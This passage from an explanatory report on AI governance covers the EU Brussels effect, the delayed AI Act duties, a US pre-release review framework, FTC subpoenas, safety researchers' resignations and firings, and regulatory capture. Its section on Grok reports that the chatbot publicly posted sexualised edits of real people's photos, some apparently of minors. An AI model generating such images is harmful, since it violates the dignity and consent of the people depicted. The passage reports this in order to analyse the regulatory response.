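- Companies prefer a single worldwide standard to a different one for each market.

The fourth condition distinguishes the Brussels effect from the competition over company registrations. A company can leave Delaware by filing papers in Texas, but moving out of Europe doesn't free it from EU rules if it still sells to consumers there.

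The fifth does the most to explain which rules spread. Suppose an EU law adds $5 to the cost of a headset, and a maker sells 1 million headsets a year outside the EU. Selling those buyers a version without the required protections would save $5 million a year. If a second production line costs $8 million a year, the maker will sell the EU version to everyone. If the only difference is a software setting that costs $1 million a year to maintain, the maker has a reason to protect only Europeans. Bradford adds that some companies keep one standard anyway, because they don't want other customers to feel less valued than Europeans.

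Websites can easily treat visitors differently by country, and many do. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from locations in ten countries and counted the connections to companies that track people. On average, the sites made 50.5% fewer such connections when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than in the eight countries outside the EU. But 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, so part of the European practice had spread. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects Europeans without changing much elsewhere.

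Several of the other countries also require websites to get consent before tracking people, but the researchers rated only Germany and Spain high on enforcement. The EU's top court also ruled that a box the website has already ticked doesn't count as consent, so website owners lost a very effective default.

### Why the effect is weaker for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung, in *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market* (2022), tentatively predicted that companies and governments outside the EU would follow its proposed AI Act, which became law in 2024. The evidence for their prediction is mixed at best.

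One reason may be that companies can do much of their compliance work separately for each market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments for and against this. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures, and running two sets of paperwork costs little compared with building the model. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a developer that has signed the code would have to pay to make a separate version for other markets.

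Both arguments could be right about different rules. A requirement to write a report will probably not spread beyond Europe, but a requirement to change how a model behaves may, unless the developer can make the change with a filter that it switches on by country.

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru was the main exception. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

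The evidence from companies' documents is more mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral, a French company, was the only one to explicitly mention the EU AI Act in the privacy documents studied. But an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, cites a sample of almost 3,000 companies in which nearly half of those that mentioned the Act were headquartered outside the EU. Companies that mention the Act have not necessarily changed their products because of it.

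The EU has also postponed some of its strictest requirements. The Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that analyzes CVs, grades exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Washington Examiner, *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*). Until then, European enforcement can't be a company's reason for following these rules worldwide.

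The delay had several causes, including American pressure and European politicians' worry about falling behind the United States and China. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposed changes did not go far enough, and tied relief from steel and aluminum tariffs to further cuts in digital regulation. So Bradford's third condition, the political will to regulate strictly, can weaken even when the market has not shrunk.

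Governments can also race each other to the bottom. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that each country drops safety rules for fear that a rival will get ahead, and that all of them end up less safe. He doubts that dropping the rules gives a country much advantage, because AI advances spread quickly. By one measure he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

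### From Grok to a ban

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI that undresses people in photographs. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on Musk's social network, X, could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly. The Star's *How AI 'deepfakes' became Elon Musk's latest scandal* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 20,000 images made with Grok. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

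The table draws mainly on two lists of official responses, Hendrix and Jahangir's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026) and The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Said they would investigate |
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Told X to remove the images and report back within 72 hours |
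| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Demanded an explanation from X |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 14 January | xAI | Restricted the editing of photos of real people |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation |
| March | EU governments and Parliament | Added a ban to their versions of the amendment |
| 16 June | European Parliament | Passed the amendment |
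| 2 December | EU | Began applying the ban |

People complained about such images before any government acted publicly. Australia's online safety regulator had received reports about them since late 2025. France and India were the first governments on these lists to respond, and both used existing laws.

xAI first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. It made its larger changes four days after Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia restored access later that month. The timing suggests that the blocks helped, but they weren't the only pressure. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, report that X also faced a possible British fine of up to 10% of its global revenue.

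xAI's response also shows how easily an AI company can split its standards. It announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But it blocked users from generating images of people in such clothing only in places "where it's illegal", and it did not name those places.

According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the Commission admitted in March that existing EU law did not ban AI systems that could make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. France and Spain pushed for a ban, and together with Germany and Slovakia they threatened to block the whole amendment unless it included one. Governments that wanted the amendment to delay the high-risk duties therefore had a strong reason to accept the ban.

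The new rule bans the sale or use of AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. This wording may not cover pictures of adults in bikinis, which were a large part of the scandal. The rule separately bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

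The EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect eleven months after the first official action, which is fast for a law, but enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU on the day the ban began. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Together, the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October.

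Like Clearview, these websites need no app store to reach people, so they are harder to stop than apps. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading, and US senators had asked Apple and Google in January to enforce their app store rules against Grok. Even a government that sets a norm may need the largest platforms to carry it out.

### A voluntary review in the United States

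The US government has used less formal methods. In an executive order on 2 June 2026, President Trump called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House in August, but the administration did not publish it.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes parts of the framework, based on sources and other reports. The framework apparently covers closed models, which people can use but not download, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One source said it doesn't clearly define either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be secret.

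Whether this review is truly voluntary depends on what a company risks by refusing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, had already called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

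The administration says companies take part by choice. The June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement and doesn't make it illegal to release a model without a review. But a company that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market has good reason to ask before releasing its own. If the critics are right, developers face something like a license without the usual protections, such as published criteria and a clear right to appeal.

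Twenty-eight groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. ARI (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, in which the groups accepted that parts might have to stay secret. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any details. Secrecy also makes the framework weaker as a norm, because developers who haven't seen the thresholds can't follow them.

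The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has turned to a much older power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

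The FTC has not announced any findings from its inquiry. The inquiry still matters for voluntary commitments because the agency can treat a broken public promise as deception. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

### Resignations and dismissals

Employees can see things that regulators and customers can't, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

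By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

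Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But the effect on their colleagues may be the same either way. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably tell assessors less, and the assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November rely partly on what employees say.

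Resigning also has drawbacks. The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. A resignation can alert the public, and losing many good researchers might slow a company down. But it also removes someone who might have objected to the next hasty release, and threatening to resign works only while careful people remain to do it.

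It is hard to show that the departures changed any company's practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside assessors more access that autumn, and Anthropic delayed a training run, but they were also responding to the Hugging Face attack, the White House accord and each other. The effect of public protest is clearer in the case of NameTag, whose code Meta removed a day after WIRED exposed it.

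### Whom the rules serve

Government rules may still leave leading firms in charge if those firms write them. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A large company may ask for strict rules because they would hurt smaller rivals more, as in the headset testing lab example.

Smaller AI developers suspect something like this in the US framework. Nolan reports that officials discussed it with only a handful of companies, and that it appears to leave out open-weight models. Some people who work on such models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look "government-approved". Others said that companies trying to catch up would gain by facing fewer obstacles. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers treat the review as an endorsement, and nobody has measured that yet.

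Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead. This convenient timing is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false.

Anthropic's draft law fits the usual objection less well than one might expect. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

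A bill like this would do little to drive out small rivals with heavy duties. If it serves Anthropic, it does so mainly by keeping the rules light for everyone. Abiri describes that kind of influence when he argues that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. A company can therefore capture a law by making it either too weak or too strict, and critics need to specify which they mean.

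A rule can benefit whoever proposes it and still be right. A Massachusetts mill that had already stopped hiring children would have gained from a national ban on child labor, because the ban would have raised its competitors' costs. That was no reason to let the competitors keep hiring children. It is better to judge a rule by whether it would be worth having if someone with nothing to gain had proposed it.

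The details can make self-serving rules less harmful. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, counts a model as "frontier" only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. A threshold like this exempts most small developers, but it would also exempt a dangerous model trained with less computing. Lawmakers may therefore have to revise it as training methods improve, and the leading companies hold much of the information they would need.
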